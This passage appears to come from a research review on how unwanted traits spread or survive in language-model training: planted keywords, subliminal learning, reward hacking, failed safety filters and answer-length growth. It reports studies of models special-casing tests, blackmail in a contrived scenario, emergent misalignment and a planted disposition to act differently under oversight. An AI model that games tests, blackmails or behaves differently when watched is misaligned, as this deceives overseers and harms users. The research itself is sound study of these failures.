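The closest experiment to planting a passenger trait selects answers with a quality judge, whereas filtered self-training often uses a correctness check. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", it wrote either a good answer that mentioned AI or a poor answer that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked samples by helpfulness and harmlessness. When answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 ranked the one without "AI" higher 79.4% of the time, so the ranking did not favor the keyword itself.

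The share of answers with the keyword still rose from 19% to 100%, both with DPO and with PPO against a reward model trained on the rankings. Picking the best of 16 samples, with no further training, raised it from 20% to 60%. The increase depended on the keyword's correlation with quality. When keyword answers were only slightly better than the rest, best-of-16 raised their share from 11% to 33%, and when the two kinds were about equally good, the share didn't rise.

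The reward model in the PPO runs had a fault: it had learned to reward the keyword itself, which had only accompanied the higher-ranked responses. It scored the version with the keyword higher in 76.9% of matched pairs. That helps explain how the keyword came to appear in responses to every test prompt, although, judging by the starting rates, only about a quarter of those prompts contained the words that triggered the planted habit.

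Hahm and colleagues isolated the other mechanism with four outside reward models, all of which scored matched answers higher when they lacked the keyword. Selecting the answers that these models scored highest still made the keyword more common, because the better answers contained it. The keyword therefore meets the rescoring test for a passenger trait. However, Hahm and colleagues did not train a model on the selected answers.

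They repeated the PPO procedure five times. Each time, they ranked new answers from the best model so far, added them to the preference data, trained a new reward model and restarted from the initial model. The keyword spread quickly in the first three repetitions, more slowly in the fourth and much less in the fifth. By then, most of the added pairs had the keyword in both answers, so they gave the new reward model no information about whether to favor it. But answer quality also improved more slowly in the last repetition.

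### The missing experiment

Africa and Mani ran one round of training and mostly filtered on confidence, agreement or a judge's score. Roe and colleagues ran many rounds but had no correctness filter. Neither group tested the case that matters most here, in which a model with a planted trait trains for several rounds on those of its own outputs that pass a correctness check. No published study appears to test this with a passenger trait and a filter that keeps or discards whole answers.

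Several studies come close to planting a trait and then training the model on outputs filtered for something else. Zhao and colleagues ran three rounds of expert iteration with a correctness filter and a measurable trait, but the trait was answer format, which affects whether a small model gets the answer right, so the filter could select for it. Soubki and colleagues tracked traits over many updates with a correctness reward, but did not plant them.

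Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, planted preferences for certain cheeses and for American companies in gpt-oss-20b, then trained it with reinforcement learning on other tasks, including coding. The preference for American companies often weakened, even when the reward did not oppose the planted preferences, while the preference for cheeses mostly survived. Answers to coding tasks seldom express either preference, so the reward had little chance to select for or against them. The changes were more likely side effects of training on shared weights.

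*Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports the opposite effect for a different trait, a planted disposition to act differently under oversight. Reinforcement learning could strengthen this disposition even without rewarding it, while a control model without planted traits mostly did not develop it.

The missing experiment would not be expensive. Researchers could train a small model to open with a compliment more often when its arithmetic is careful, then train it on only its own correct answers for ten rounds, with new questions each round. A second model would start out giving compliments equally often whether or not its arithmetic was careful, and a third would train on the same number of answers chosen at random. If compliments became more common only in the first model, and leveled off at the rate found among careful answers, the result would support the simple theory of passenger traits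 in its first direct test in a language model.

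## Experiments in which a trait survives a filter meant to remove it

A developer who dislikes a trait can set the filter to discard every output that shows it. Outputs with the trait then have a pass rate of zero in the formula for a pass-or-fail filter. The trait therefore disappears from the kept outputs in a single round, and a model that reproduced those outputs perfectly would never show it again.

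The formula describes the kept text, however, and the trained model can differ from it. A judge may recognise only the blatant form of a trait and let milder forms through. The kept outputs may contain reasoning that usually leads to the trait but didn't in those samples. If every sample for a prompt shows the trait, the filter discards that prompt entirely, so training never gives the model another way to answer it.

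### Honest solutions that taught a model to hack

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. An honest program fails the wrong test. A program can pass it only by treating that input as a special case, which they counted as a hack. The experiment had three steps:

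1. They sampled answers under a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) that told the model to pass the tests, even by special-casing, or it wouldn't be rewarded. The model hacked in 28% of its answers.
2. They sampled ten answers per problem, selected ones that were not hacks, and removed any hacks that remained. This left 146 examples.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on those examples without the system prompt.

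The trained model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind, although every example in its training data ended in an honest solution. When the researchers kept the system prompt in the training data, training on the same examples reduced hacking.

Hacks that got past the filter are unlikely to explain the effect. The judge, another language model, missed two or three, but the researchers found them by hand and removed them. The effect also first appeared in a multiple-choice version of the task, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was needed to identify the hack.

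The trait more likely spread through the reasoning before the answers. The model mentioned the test cases in its reasoning in half of the kept examples, said it intended to pass the tests in 32%, and pointed out that a test was wrong in 20%. In one example, the model noticed that a test gave 20 as the minimum of 10, 20 and 0, considered adding a special case, and then wrote the correct function.

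The effect of training depends on how the kept examples differ from what the model would write under the training prompt. Suppose the model reasons about the tests in 20% of its answers to the plain prompt and 60% of its answers to the encouraging one. Filtering out hacks lowers the 60% to 50%, but training on the kept answers with the plain prompt still pushes the rate up from 20% towards 50%.

The same examples also teach the model to follow such reasoning with an honest solution, so hacking can rise or fall overall. If reasoning about the tests rises from 20% to 50% of answers, and the chance that it ends in a hack falls from 30% to 20%, hacking rises from 6% to 10% of answers. In a model that already reasons about the tests in 80% of its answers, the same drop in that chance cuts hacking from 24% to 16%.

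That would explain the mixed results on other models. Azarbal and colleagues trained three more OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had both hacked often before training. In every model, training without the system prompt led to more hacking than training with it.

The post doesn't test training on the programs alone, without the reasoning. If hacking still rose in that case, the reasoning could not be the whole explanation. Azarbal agreed with readers that this test would be valuable.

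The researchers say this mechanism is "almost certainly not" why frontier models hack today. They worry that any training that makes a model think more about hacking could also make it hack more, however well the grader catches hacks. Whether training makes large models reason more about graders is a separate question.

This result comes from a difference between the sampling prompt and the training prompt. Ordinary filtered self-training uses the same prompt for both, but the prompts differ whenever developers sample with a helpful instruction and then delete it before training, as STaR did with its hinted questions.

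### Traits carried by unrelated text

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported a case in which even the reasoning could not explain how a trait spread. They used distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's outputs. They prompted the teacher to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, an effect they called subliminal learning.

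Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the procedure with several animals on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The teacher received a system prompt about its favourite animal and then continued lists of three-digit numbers. A filter rejected any continuation that contained anything except numbers and separators. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining continuations, without the teacher's system prompt, and asked it questions such as what its favourite animal was. Training on numbers from a teacher prompted to favour wolves raised the share of answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%.

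Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about why this can happen when the two models share a starting point. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. A simplified version of the argument is short. Let the student start with weights θ and let the teacher's weights be θ + d, where d is small. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If training reduces the squared difference, the student's first step is proportional to JᵀJd. The overlap between this step and the teacher's shift d is

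d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|²,

which is never negative. The step therefore moves the student towards the teacher or, at worst, sideways, whatever the input was about. If the student had started from unrelated weights, most of the difference in outputs would reflect those weights, and the argument would fail.

The theorem covers a single training step, not a whole training run, and a small move towards the teacher doesn't guarantee that the student will show the trait. In many experiments, the teacher got its trait from a prompt rather than from altered weights, so the theorem applies to them only to the extent that the prompt acts like a small change in the weights.

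The effect is also sensitive to how the model is fine-tuned. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small correction to each. The rank of the correction limits how complicated it can be. The share of answers that mentioned wolves was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. Across the animals they tested, transfer disappeared when they trained all the weights.

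The effect depended just as much on context. The student was trained with Qwen's default system prompt, which contains the model's name. Without that prompt at test time, the rank-32 student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of answers. For cats and eagles, the researchers switched off the LoRA correction only at the tokens of the word "Qwen", which removed most of the effect. They conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA settings and context. That conclusion may be too strong for the OpenAI models on which Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

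More data makes the transferred trait clearer. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, compared each student with one trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait. They tested 16 favourite animals and checked whether the intended animal gained more than every alternative on a fixed list. This happened for 2 of the 16 animals with 1,000 examples and for 14 with 40,000. Small datasets often produced a similar animal instead, such as a lion in place of a tiger. When the total number of training examples, including repeats, was fixed at 60,000, the effect still grew with the number of distinct examples.

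Dong and colleagues also had a teacher with an "evil" system prompt write the data. On 300 test questions, language-model judges rated 2.0% of the control student's answers unsafe. The rate was 10.7% for a student trained on 10,000 examples from the evil teacher and 33.7% for one trained on 40,000. A developer who tested a small pilot dataset could therefore miss a trait that would be obvious with the full dataset. The researchers found some transfer between different model families, though it was noisier, so a shared starting model helps but may not be necessary.

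Most defences require someone to know which trait to look for, but Egan and colleagues propose a way to find an unknown one. A single teacher model generates several datasets on different tasks, and the researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the same base model on each. The weight changes differ because each dataset teaches different skills, but a trait that the teacher passes on through every dataset changes the weights in nearly the same way each time. The method computes S⁻¹m, where m is the average weight change and S is the covariance of the changes across datasets. Multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks the directions that vary a lot between datasets and leaves the one that stays nearly the same.

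When the researchers strongly amplified that direction in a model, it mentioned the teacher's favourite animal in answers to unrelated prompts. Removing the direction suppressed the preference and barely reduced performance on the tasks.

The method is poorly suited to hitchhiking because it assumes that the strength of the trait is unrelated to the skills each dataset requires. A habit of checking arithmetic will be strongest in datasets that need arithmetic, and a compliment that goes with careful working will be more common in datasets that need care, so the method may miss both.

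In filtered self-training, the teacher and the student always share a starting model, but subliminal transfer also needs a difference between them. When a model trains on its own fresh samples, that difference, d, is zero, so the student has no different teacher to move towards. A difference appears when each round restarts from the original model, as in Singh and colleagues' method, or when a company trains one student on the outputs of several specialist models built from the same base. A trait that the filter removed from the text could then return through text that looks clean.

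That is possible but has not been shown. In Roe and colleagues' repeated rounds, restarted models rarely showed more of a trait than their predecessors, even when they trained on text that openly displayed it. Transfer through clean text alone would probably be weaker and fade over the rounds.

### Dropping prompts and replacing answers

Filters also disappoint in the fine-tuning of production models. Google DeepMind found that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together cause most safety-relevant traits in its Gemini models, while later stages such as reinforcement learning contribute less. Filtering the fine-tuning data therefore looked like a natural remedy, but it worked surprisingly poorly. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* investigated the reasons, using three traits of Gemini:

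- Negative emotion is distress in the model's replies when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.
- Date confusion is doubt, in its reasoning or its answer, that the year is really 2026. The test used 800 requests to summarise documents from that year.
- Blackmail occurs in a contrived test scenario that gives the model an opportunity for it.

The team considered seven explanations. Mild examples of a trait might get through the filter, or the trait might spread subliminally. The data might evoke a Gemini character that the model learned about in pretraining, or it might fit best with an assistant that has the trait, even after the obvious examples are gone. The prompts might not cover the test situations, so the model relies on habits from pretraining, or some prompts might distort its behaviour regardless of the answers. Finally, pretraining might have fixed the trait so firmly that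 no fine-tuning data would remove it.

In one experiment, researchers trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, varying only which model wrote the answers. With answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the student showed date confusion and blackmail. Both traits largely disappeared with Olmo's original answers, which came from two other models, and with answers from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. Negative emotion fell with the switch to these prompts, regardless of which model wrote the answers.

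These results rule out the possibility that date confusion and blackmail were fixed in pretraining, and the prompts can't be the main cause. The team also counts the results as evidence against subliminal learning, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash start from different weights. But Dong and colleagues found transfer between model families, which weakens that argument.

To find the answers responsible for date confusion, the team then selected the 734 prompts for which either model's answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they selected the 540 for which either answer involved role play. Both selections gave the same pattern.

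| Answers to the selected prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Trait in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Original Olmo data | Present |
| Original Olmo data | Gemini | Absent |
| None, because the team dropped the prompts | Gemini | Present |

Replacing the answers to 5 to 7% of the prompts removed the trait, while dropping the same prompts had almost no effect. The remaining Gemini answers were enough to bring the trait back, but the team couldn't tell whether this was because they contained milder forms of it or because they implied the same kind of assistant. Blackmail was especially easy to transfer. It increased with Gemini answers to just 89 of the 10,000 prompts, all cases in which a model had refused a request.

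This was distillation from a different model, and self-training has no direct counterpart to changing the teacher. The difference between dropping a prompt and replacing its answer still applies. If a filter rejects one answer and keeps another to the same prompt, the model trains on the alternative. If every sample fails, the prompt drops out, and the model's behaviour on it depends on what it learns from the remaining data. Prompts on which the trait is strongest are the most likely to drop out.

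Keeping another of the model's own answers is a weaker remedy than the one in the table, because a model's clean answers can contain the same habits in a milder form, as GPT-4o-mini's honest programs did. Google DeepMind took its replacements from models without Gemini's habits.

Rosser and Lee ran a broader test of removing examples in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They fine-tuned a partly trained version of OLMo 3 with LoRA on about 25,000 examples and measured seven behaviours, including using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They scored every example for its likely influence on each behaviour, using a language-model judge, probes of the model's internal activity and several methods that needed more compute. They then removed the top 10% or 25% and trained again. Removing the chosen examples rarely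 worked better than removing the same number at random.

Fewer than 0.2% of the training examples paired "valid" with a word like "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the top 10% of examples did not make the model use this pairing less often. Removing all bold markers from the training text did not reduce the share of answers with bold type. Most of the behaviours also appeared in a model trained only on coding problems. Rosser and Lee suspect that their model had already learned these behaviours as part of an assistant character, and that almost any fine-tuning as an assistant elicits that character.

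Filtering worked when the trait had a definite source. Rosser and Lee's filters clearly reduced only one behaviour, refusal of harmful requests, which didn't increase at all in the model trained only on code. They also planted emergent misalignment by mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing half the examples at random lowered the rate to 13.9%, while removing the half the judge picked, which included 97% of the bad advice, lowered it to zero.

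A model in filtered self-training resembles the harder case because it already has the trait when the round begins. Deleting the examples that show the trait doesn't by itself make the model unlearn it. Training on the remaining examples has to reduce it.

### Naming the trait in the training prompt

Inoculation prompting leaves the unwanted examples in the data and changes the prompt in front of them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on these answers learned both habits. When the researchers put the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it for testing, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the prompt was about capitals instead, the model still often answered in Spanish but without the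 capitals.

The prompt also works when only some of the examples show the trait. After training on an even mix of Spanish and French answers, the model used Spanish about 60% of the time. When the researchers added the Spanish prompt only to the Spanish examples, the model reliably answered in French.

The method has a more practical use against emergent misalignment, which the researchers produced by fine-tuning models on insecure code, reward hacks or odd tastes in art and music. In all three cases, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts sharply reduced the misalignment, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

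Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. The arithmetic of fine-tuning supports this, because the push on a token is roughly proportional to one minus its current probability. If the model would begin an answer in Spanish with a probability of 0.1% without the prompt, the push is near its maximum. A prompt that raises the probability to 95% cuts the push to about a twentieth of that.

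The prompt's content matters, as this explanation predicts. A similar prompt that didn't mention the flaw in the code didn't protect the model. In another test, the researchers first taught a model that an assistant named Bob speaks Spanish, and "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation prompt. The same approach had a weaker effect with Alice, who wrote in capitals.

The perfect-labels experiment does the reverse of inoculation. Inoculation adds an explanation that was missing when the model wrote the text. Azarbal and colleagues sampled under a prompt that explained the talk about tests and then deleted the prompt, so the model learned to talk about tests without it. They report that training on honest answers with the prompt removed caused nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on only hacks. But the ordinary training kept the prompt asking for hacks, which may have acted as an inoculation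 and reduced the hacking.

In filtered self-training, developers could sample with a plain prompt, keep the passing outputs, and add an instruction naming the unwanted trait to the prompts before training. They would need to know about the trait first, which is often the difficulty with hitchhiking. In Tan and colleagues' tests, inoculated models still gave misaligned answers on rare occasions, and did so more readily under some other system prompts, including one about code security. Small changes in the instruction's wording also affected the results, with "malicious" protecting better than "evil". They tested only supervised fine-tuning.

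Reinforcement learning makes the method harder to use because the model samples its outputs under the training prompt, so a prompt that permits hacking also encourages it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters learned under such a prompt to exploit a loophole in an arithmetic task almost 100% of the time. When the researchers removed the prompt for testing, hacking almost disappeared.

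Other results are less encouraging. In *Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”*, the best general prompt told the model to hack without explaining how. A model trained with that prompt still hacked about half the time once it was removed. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, repeated an Anthropic experiment in which learning to hack led to wider misalignment. Anthropic had found that inoculation helped, but in the repeat a "please hack" prompt gave the highest average misalignment. The rates were low and the error bars wide, so this is weak evidence against inoculation.

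Teaching a model in advance that reward hacking is acceptable doesn't seem to replace giving it permission in the prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then learned to hack on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, and the documents did not protect it from emergent misalignment.

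## Longer answers in real training runs

Length is the best-measured trait in real training runs, because counting tokens doesn't require a judge. Answers have grown longer in training with reward models, correctness checks and language-model judges that use marking schemes. The growth has at least three causes. A judge may score long answers higher, which is a faulty reward. Longer reasoning may help a model reach the right answer, which makes length a helpful trait. The formula that turns rewards into weight changes may also treat long and short answers differently, so length can change even if neither the judge nor the task favours longer answers.

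### Judges that score long answers higher

The standard early measurements come from Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models using PPO and reward models learned from three preference datasets: WebGPT (human ratings of answers to general questions), Stack (upvotes on technical answers) and RLCD (synthetic preferences between chatbot replies). To separate length from other changes, they sorted outputs by length into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. Any gain in reward beyond these within-bin gains came from outputs moving to longer bins.

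They also trained models with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. The win rates below are against the starting model, as judged by language models imitating human raters.

| Preference data | Mean tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain at equal length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
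| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

Stack answers started close to the length limit, which left less room for length to raise the reward.

The judges' possible preference for long answers can't fully explain these win rates. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave longer answers than training on length did, yet those answers won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for diverging from the starting model prevented padding and led to more descriptive answers. If so, descriptiveness increased as a side effect of rewarding length.

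Length can also grow over repeated rounds. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B write four answers per prompt in each round and score each out of five, then used DPO to train it to prefer the best to the worst. Over three successive models, the average answer length on the AlpacaEval benchmark rose from 1,092 to 1,552 to 2,552 (probably in characters, the benchmark's usual unit), and the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 15.4% to 20.4%. Yuan and colleagues note that length may explain part of the improvement in win rate. Length grew by 42% in the first round of self-judging and 64% in the second, so there was no sign of levelling off. Each round continued from the previous model, as in the preference experiments where Roe and colleagues saw planted traits compound.

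More recent judges often score answers against a list of criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training with such a judge. Longer answers met more of the criteria that required something to be present, but length had almost no relationship with meeting the criteria that required something to be absent. This is only a correlation, but the likely reason is that when most criteria list things to include, each extra sentence is another chance to meet one.

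The training prompts affect answer length as much as the judge does. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model whose AlpacaEval answers averaged 668 tokens before training. Training with answer checkers shortened them to 434–440 tokens. Training with a reward model shortened them to 400 when the prompts were mathematics problems but lengthened them to 729 when they were chat requests. Reward-model training also raised the model's win rate, partly because the answers were better, since the gain remained in a version of the benchmark that adjusts for length.

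### Longer reasoning under a correctness check

R1-Zero is the best-known case of answers growing longer in training without a judge scoring their style. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while its reasoning grew steadily longer. At step 8,200 of 10,400, the developers raised the maximum output length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy and length both jumped. The old limit had probably been cutting some answers off, which is good evidence that at least part of the extra length was useful.

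But a correctness reward doesn't always lengthen answers. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports falling median lengths for Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), a vision-language model trained with the same algorithm each time wrote much shorter answers when it learned from one dataset, and longer answers when the researchers added a set of mathematics problems. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), GRPO with a correctness reward shrank answers to audio questions almost to nothing. These results fit the theory of helpful traits, which predicts that length grows only where longer answers pass more often on the training tasks.

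Even a model that benefits from long reasoning writes much of it after reaching its answer. *Concise-9B* (Lorup, 2026) interrupted the reasoning of Qwen3.5-9B every 2,048 tokens, made it answer immediately, and found the point after which every forced answer matched the final one. 54% of the reasoning tokens came after that point on a set of hard problems, and 64% on a broader set.

Those tokens aren't all waste, because the point can only be identified in hindsight. Stopping as soon as three forced answers in a row agreed lowered the model's accuracy by 2.4 to 9.2 percentage points, so some of the later reasoning corrects answers that had looked settled.

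### How dividing by length makes long wrong answers cheap

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that the standard GRPO formula can lengthen answers for a reason unrelated to their content. The effect arises in three steps:

1. GRPO gives every token its answer's score.
2. The formula adds up the contributions of the answer's tokens and divides the total by the number of tokens.
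3. The log probability of a whole answer is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so dividing by length weakens the push on the whole answer.

Suppose two right answers score +1 and two wrong ones score −1.

| Answer | Tokens | Push on the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 200 | +0.005 |
| Right, long | 1,000 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, short | 200 | −0.005 |
| Wrong, long | 1,000 | −0.001 |

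Training pushes the long wrong answer down only a fifth as hard as the short wrong one, so the formula favours longer answers when the model is wrong. Among right answers, the short one gets the larger boost.

These two effects can cancel out in the average length. If right and wrong answers start with the same mix of lengths, and training could change each answer's probability separately, the first step would leave the average unchanged. A growing gap in length between wrong and right answers is therefore the clearest sign of the flaw. But all answers share one set of weights, so a model that learns to ramble from its wrong answers may start to ramble in its right ones too.

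The correction, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), divides by a constant instead of the answer's length. It also stops dividing scores by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Liu and colleagues compared the two formulas on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a reward only for correct answers to mathematics problems. Length rose along with reward under both. With GRPO, length kept rising after reward growth had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this increase. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter, and its overall accuracy was similar to GRPO's. Because Dr. GRPO makes both changes at once, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the length division.

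All five open-source PPO implementations they examined had the same division, although the PPO formula doesn't contain it. Training runs with either method may therefore have produced longer answers partly by accident. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, lists Dr. GRPO among the established fixes.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the flaw also contributed to R1-Zero's growth. That is less certain, because the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each answer as a whole and does not divide by length. The code may have differed.

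Filtered self-training discards wrong answers, so this lighter penalty on long wrong answers can't arise. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than fine-tuning on correct answers alone. Filtered self-training may even shorten answers by accident if the fine-tuning code averages the loss within each kept answer instead of summing over all tokens, because short correct answers then have more influence per token.

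### Deleting a feature and scoring the answer again

When answers grow under a reward model, developers need to know whether the judge pays for length or for something that comes with it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, turn the rescoring test into a measurement for features that they can remove cleanly, such as headings or list markers. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They define a feature's price as the average of

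score of the answer − score of the same answer with only that feature deleted.

The feature's direct effect on the judge's score can then be compared with the plain covariance between the feature and the score across answers to the same prompt. If headings have a positive covariance but no direct effect, they occur alongside something else that raises the score. Headings can also raise the score directly but appear mostly in weak answers, in which case the covariance may be zero or negative.

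Deleting one feature at a time can underestimate how much the features together affect the score. Removing headings and bold type lowered the score by 0.174 standard deviations, and removing list markers lowered it by 0.028, but removing all of them lowered it by 0.485. Tested alone, list markers might therefore seem like a trait that isn't selected for, even though having some kind of formatting raises the judge's score. The joint deletion also merged the lines of each list into a paragraph, which may account for some of the extra loss.

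Length is harder to test because shortening an answer also changes it in other ways. The closest substitute in the study is the drop in score after deleting one random sentence.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the rewards given for individual features or the covariances better predict what training does. They retrained a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model in eight ways, raising or lowering its rewards for headings and bold type, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. A ninth version kept the original rewards. Starting from each of six trained models, they ran 200 steps of reinforcement learning with each of the nine versions, for 54 runs in all.

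Two forecasts were made before the runs, using samples of the starting models' answers. One used the covariance between each feature and the change in score. The other used only the changes in deletion prices and how features tend to occur together. Both correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which the forecast was consistent across the six starting models, but they differed on the size of the changes.

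| Feature | Change explained by covariance | Change explained by deletion prices |
|---|---|---|
| Headings and bold type | 71% | 87% |
| List markers | 91% | 66% |
| Length | 84% | 7% |
| All three together | 82% | 50% |

The reward-based forecast failed to predict the growth in length. It includes how often long answers contain headings and lists, so it should have captured that growth if length had increased only because formatting did. Adding the change in how much the judge rewarded a random sentence raised the share the forecast explained across all three features from 50% to 73%. Retraining a judge to reward formatting therefore seems to have changed how much it rewarded extra text as well. In these runs, the growth in length looks more like the result of a faulty reward than a passenger trait.

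The 82% is a somewhat favorable estimate. It excludes two of the eight retrained judges because, by the end of training, 48% and 30% of the answers under them reached the length limit. Including them hardly changed the result for covariance (83%) but cut the result for deletion prices to 15%. The researchers also fitted the overall strength of each feature's response after seeing the results. In a stricter test that kept those strengths fixed and used better-trained judges, the covariance explained 66% of the changes. With GRPO, the covariance explained 75% and deletion prices explained 55%.

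This is a forecast, unlike the accounting by Soubki and colleagues, because it requires only samples from the current model and scores from both judges. But it can become inaccurate as training continues. The same method ranked the retrained judges by how much unearned reward (reward that stronger judges did not support) they would produce. The ranking was nearly right for the first 30 steps but had reversed by step 200. After one edit that reduced the reward for formatting, the covariance had roughly doubled by step 400 in one setting and changed sign in another. All of these tests used one small model and related judges.

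*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the same group, estimated that length was associated with 14 to 30% of the unearned reward, depending on the model and judge. With one model and judge, answers grew from 218 to 847 tokens. The study also checked three public model series, Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. In all three, formatting became more common during preference training but stayed level in the final stage, which rewarded correct answers. The extra formatting in these models therefore more likely came from the judge of style than from the correctness reward.

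### Training for shorter correct answers

Simple length penalties have worked poorly when a reward model judges quality. Singhal and colleagues found that a length penalty often stopped the reward from rising. Training did work on RLCD, but the answers, which averaged 72 tokens instead of 94, won only 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, a penalty cut answers to 152 tokens and lowered their win rate against the starting model from 66.6% to 60.4%.

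Matching the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in the reward model's training data had mixed results. On Stack, it shortened answers from 257 to 148 tokens, and the shorter answers won 57% of comparisons with answers from ordinary PPO. On RLCD, the reward model still scored long answers higher. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance, so without length differences it had learned almost nothing about which answers people preferred.

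Developers can select short answers directly if they have a correctness check. *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning models on their own shortest correct answers, some of them prompted with concise examples. This made reasoning about 30% shorter and maintained accuracy. *Sample More to Think Less* (2025) describes a similar filter inside GRPO, which involves sampling more answers per prompt and training only on the shortest or on those with the most reward per token. The best version removed 79.5% of the excess length that ordinary GRPO added, with no statistically significant change in accuracy.

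Lorup's study gives the most detailed account of what such a filter removes. Each of two rounds used about 3,000 problems. Qwen3.5-9B wrote four answers per problem, and Lorup kept the two shortest correct ones and a small number of answers the model wrote after reading all four. On 8,983 new problems, the trained model used 34% fewer tokens and scored 82.0%, compared with 82.2% before training. 86% of the reasoning tokens it saved came from after the answer had settled.

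The trained model did worse on the problems that need the most reasoning. When both models could use up to 80,000 tokens, it solved 25 fewer of 1,276 hard problems, with a wide uncertainty range of 1 to 49. Of those 25 losses, 15 were in competition mathematics. The training samples had a budget of about 8,000 tokens, so the filter also excluded every solution that needed more, which may have contributed to the loss. The same recipe reduced token use by only 1 to 4% on Olmo-3-7B-Think, and Lorup suggests that the reduction depends on how wordy the model is initially.

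A reward that penalizes length only in correct answers lets incorrect ones grow longer. *Residual Advantage* (2026) describes a training run with such a reward. Correct answers stayed below about 4,000 tokens, while incorrect ones were mostly between 9,000 and 12,000, close to the limit. This was a single run, but dividing by length would favour the same pattern of short correct answers and long incorrect ones.

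## Confident tone and flattery in real training runs

A confident tone is a fault only when the answer is wrong, so researchers compare confidence with accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. An error of 0.10 means that confidence differs from accuracy by ten percentage points on average.

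A model's confidence can mean the probability it assigns to its own tokens, the confidence level it outputs when prompted for one, or how confident its wording sounds. Training can raise one of these while lowering another.

### What a right-or-wrong filter does to certainty

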